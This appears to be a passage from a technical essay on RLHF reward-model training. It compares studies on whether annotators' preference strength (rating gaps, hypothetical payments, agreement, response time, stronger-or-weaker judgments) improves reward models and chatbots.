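Before training, Wang and colleagues dropped the 10% of pairs that annotators disagreed on most, along with those whose average preference rounded to zero. When they put the disputed pairs back, their best reward model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. That supports dropping disputed pairs, but a developer who collects only one judgment per pair can't identify them. In the Reddit project, dropping low-confidence judgments made the reward model worse.

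Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, studied how preference strength affects training. They had no human measure of strength, so they trained ten reward models on the same choices and averaged how far the models scored each chosen response above the rejected one. When a user asked for a singer's home address, the refusal had an average lead of 9.2. When another asked for help with a running routine, the two responses were almost the same question in different words, and the lead was close to zero. In other pairs the chosen response scored lower than the rejected one, which suggests that the annotator picked the wrong one.

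The researchers then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. The remaining tenths were useful, but the strongest didn't give the best model. A developer who kept only the widest gaps might therefore discard better training data than they kept.

Narrow rating gaps would probably be less harmful than the weakest tenths in this experiment. Those tenths contained choices that the reward models scored as wrong, and a careless annotator can make a wrong choice with a wide gap as easily as with a narrow one.

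Wang, Zheng and colleagues also tried softening every label by the same amount. This helped considerably on the strongest tenth of the data, where a model trained with ordinary labels quickly reduced its training loss to almost zero by learning superficial patterns. Labels based on rating gaps, however, would be softer for narrow gaps but stay near 100% for the widest ones, unless a developer capped them at, say, 90%.

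### Training on what people would pay

The best evidence that annotators' own judgments of how strongly they prefer a response can improve training comes from the hypothetical payments that Whitfill and Slocum collected for *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Their annotators priced the better response in over 25,000 pairs and reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing. In one pair, the worse response to a question about data structures was just the error message "#NAME?" and the better one was a full answer, an improvement priced at 6.34. In another, both responses explained the term "nuclear family" adequately, and the improvement was priced at 0.13.

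Whitfill and Slocum trained with the regression method, using the payments as targets. They adapted it to DPO, which calculates the lead from how much training has raised the language model's probability of writing each response. On pairs held back from training, the squared error between leads and payments was 56% smaller than after ordinary DPO. That comparison favours the payment-trained model because it had learned the payments' units. A model trained on choices could get the relative sizes of the differences right and still have a large error if all its leads were twice the payments.

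The three experiments on the trained models are more informative. The first used pairs of AI systems that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could judge whole systems. Annotators chose and priced the better response to each prompt, then stated which system they preferred. Training produced a mixture of the two systems, and counted as a success if the mixture gave more weight to the preferred one. Training on payments succeeded in 90.3% of 401 cases, and training on choices succeeded in 83.3%.

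The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The published percentages imply that the annotator had no preference between the systems in 12 of them. In the other 36, payments led to the system the annotator preferred 32 times, and choices led to it 4 times. Payments may have had an advantage, because an annotator who has just priced three improvements can add up the prices before naming a favourite. But the result supports the practical point of the impossibility theorem, since choices on each prompt left out information that annotators used to judge the systems.

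The second experiment replaced the annotators with an existing reward model, whose scores served as the true values. Training on exact score differences gave a chatbot a 50% higher average score than training on choices, and training for 2,000 steps on the differences worked better than training for over 14,000 on choices. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that preference strength would be worth recording even if it meant collecting only a tenth as many labels. But the simulated gaps had no noise, and the same reward model both supplied the labels and scored the resulting chatbots, so the benefit would almost certainly be smaller with ratings from real people.

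The third experiment trained chatbots on the annotators' real payments or choices.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, where the difference is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
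| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged which pairs were important and which differed in substance or style. Using the payments in training didn't help the chatbot get more pairs right overall. It did better on expensive improvements but 11 points worse on pairs that differed in style. A company building a writing assistant might not want that result, unless its own annotators were willing to pay for style.

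Whitfill and Slocum point out that the payment-trained chatbot won about 55% more contests on Arena-Hard than the other chatbot, but both win rates are very low. If each of the 500 prompts counts as a separate contest, the payment-trained chatbot won about 30 and the other about 19, and a difference of 11 could be due to chance. Neither chatbot favoured the preferred response much more than half the time, so this is a weak demonstration of either method.

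Payments also have advantages over slider gaps. The annotator prices the improvement while looking at both responses, so the measure contains the error of one answer rather than two. Money has no upper limit like the 100 on a slider, and a dollar is supposed to be worth the same on every prompt. If annotators used the slider scale differently for each prompt, regression on slider gaps would set the wrong targets.

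### Using only the order of the gaps

Regression on raw gaps also assumes that a 10-point gap means the same strength of preference from every annotator. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann and colleagues avoid that assumption by using only the order of strength signals within a group, such as one annotator's judgments. If an annotator's ratings differ by 40 points on one pair and 10 on another, the reward model should score the preferred response higher in both pairs, and by a wider margin in the first. Gaps of 12 and 3 from a more reserved annotator would give the same training target.

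If L₁ is the model's lead on the firmer preference and L₂ its lead on the weaker one, the method gives the annotator's ranking a probability of

exp(L₁)/(exp(L₁) + exp(L₂) + 1) × exp(L₂)/(exp(L₂) + 1)

The 1 stands for an imaginary pair with a lead of zero, which always comes last in the ranking. This term penalises the model for putting a rejected response ahead of the chosen one. With leads of 2 and 1, the probability is 49% and the loss is 0.72. Reversing the leads lowers the probability to 22% and raises the loss to 1.53. With a single pair, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, and a lead of 1 gives the usual loss of 0.31.

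Keeping only the order of the gaps discards a lot of information, because gaps of 40, 39 and 5 produce the same ranking as gaps of 40, 10 and 5. In theory, enough rankings can still recover the true scores, apart from their unit and zero point. Rankings could also distinguish the nursing and writing companies if their annotators ranked the same preferences in opposite orders.

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated choices, using simulated response times to indicate the strength of each preference. Each group of judgments had its own typical speed, as different annotators would. The method matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61–83% of the data. A regression that estimated strength directly from response time, ignoring the differences in speed, did worse than training without response times. Regression on raw slider gaps could fail in the same way when annotators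 differ in how widely they spread their ratings.

The researchers then trained reward models on real annotators' judgments from MultiPref and tested them on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. They repeated each method 30 times with different splits of the data. The results depended on where the strength signal came from:

- Agreement among the four annotators of each pair raised the score by 3.0 points over plain training. It also matched plain training with about 30% fewer pairs.
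- Each annotator's own statement that a preference was slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.
- Response time performed poorly, even though the researchers compared times only within one annotator's judgments of texts of similar length.

Response time may have failed because it included the time MultiPref's annotators spent grading the strength of their preference, rating several qualities and justifying their answers. A simpler form might give more useful times, although they would still include reading time.

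Agreement among annotators gave the clearest improvement, but measuring it requires several judgments of each pair, and one-off collection gathers only one. Stated strength is closer to a rating gap because it comes from one person. But with only two grades, the method can rank two of an annotator's preferences by strength only if she called one slight and the other clear. A slider would let it rank nearly any two, though many of those rankings would depend on differences of a few points, which might be noise.

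Kaufmann and colleagues also trained models on random rankings of strength. These models predicted held-out MultiPref choices better than the main plain-trained models, but had no such advantage on RewardBench 2. The ranking loss seems to have reduced overfitting whatever the rankings contained. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports better robot control and text generation from a loss that adjusts its scaling for each pair using only the choices. An improvement after adding rating gaps therefore doesn't prove that the gaps were informative. A developer needs to compare the real gaps with shuffled ones under the same loss to show that.

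### Asking which preference is stronger

A developer could also show an annotator two comparisons and ask directly which preference is stronger, as *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes. The model's current lead on the weaker preference becomes the margin for the stronger one. If the model leads by 0.4 on a choice between two poems and by 1 on a choice between two medicine doses, and the annotator says the second preference is stronger, the loss is −ln σ(1 − 0.4), or 0.44. The method holds the 0.4 fixed during that step because the model could otherwise lower the loss by ranking the poems wrongly.

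Chittepu and colleagues expect people to find this easier than giving a number, but they didn't test it on people. An annotator would have to read four responses to give one answer, which could cancel out the saving in effort.

The labels came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models score the responses. In the first test, those scores also determined which preference was stronger. The second test used 5,000 pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini judged which preference was stronger instead. The table shows how often a reward model judged each chatbot's answers better than those of a chatbot trained with plain DPO.

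| Training method | Strength order from scores | Strength order from GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin of 1 | 54.9% | 53.1% |
| Margin equal to the score gap | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| Weight equal to the score gap | 53.7% | 50.7% |
| Margin from the stronger-or-weaker question | 62.4% | 62.2% |

The second and third rows are unusually relevant to rating gaps because the score gap is the difference between two ratings. The same scores determined the winners, so all the methods learned from the same choices. Margins based on the gaps did about 4 to 6 points better than a fixed margin, which suggests that the size of the gaps was useful. But the ratings came from several language models combined, not from one person with a slider. The judge had also been trained on UltraFeedback, so it probably favoured chatbots trained on that dataset's score gaps. In the first test, the score-gap margin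 beat a fixed margin by only 0.7 points on AlpacaEval, well within the error.

In both of Chittepu and colleagues' tests, score-gap margins produced better chatbots than weighting did, although weighting was slightly better at predicting which response won. Weighting also did better in the HelpSteer2-Preference reward models, but that test measured something different from chatbot quality.

They also built a second version of their method that gave weak preferences as much representation as strong ones. It predicted the winner 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the version in the table, but the chatbot's win rate fell from 62.4% to 57.8%. The second version had learned to predict weak preferences at the expense of strong ones. A developer who compares methods only by how often they predict the winner could therefore pick the worse one.

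### Training on people's slider ratings

PRISM has the human slider ratings that these experiments lack, but projects that train on it can easily end up using only the direction. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained a reward model on 26,876 PRISM pairs with a loss that ignored the size of the gaps. He then used the slider ratings to fit a separate line for each participant:

rating = slope × reward score + offset

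Participants with few ratings would get unreliable lines, so he pulled each participant's estimate towards the average for everyone. The participant's own estimate has a weight of τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is how much the true values vary between people and V is the uncertainty in that participant's estimate. If the two are equal, the result is halfway between the participant's estimate and the average. This correction is gentler than dividing by one person's standard deviation.

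The separate lines reduced the typical error in predicting a rating from 25.5 points to 23.3. Part of this improvement appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward scores, because it came from learning each person's offset, which doesn't affect gaps. The part that came from better slopes, which would matter for gaps, was smaller.

With the lines, the model still predicted the right winner 68.3% of the time. Raj explains that this rate couldn't change, because a line with a positive slope can't change which of two responses is ahead. The study is useful for putting annotators on a common scale, but it doesn't test whether a reward model learns more from gaps than from choices.

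Nobody appears to have compared a model trained on people's slider gaps with one trained on the same people's choices. The payment study comes closest, but its annotators priced each improvement directly. A developer could run part of this comparison on PRISM by training three models on the same pairs: one with only the direction of each preference, one with the real gaps, and one with each participant's gaps shuffled among their own pairs. If the model trained on real gaps does better than the one trained on shuffled gaps, the size of the gaps must contain useful information. The test should treat opening and later turns separately, since PRISM's design makes the later gaps smaller.

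This still wouldn't show whether rating gaps are better than declared choices, because PRISM's winners come from the ratings. Broukhim and colleagues collected both ratings and declared choices from the same people, but on only 100 pairs, far too few to train a reward model.
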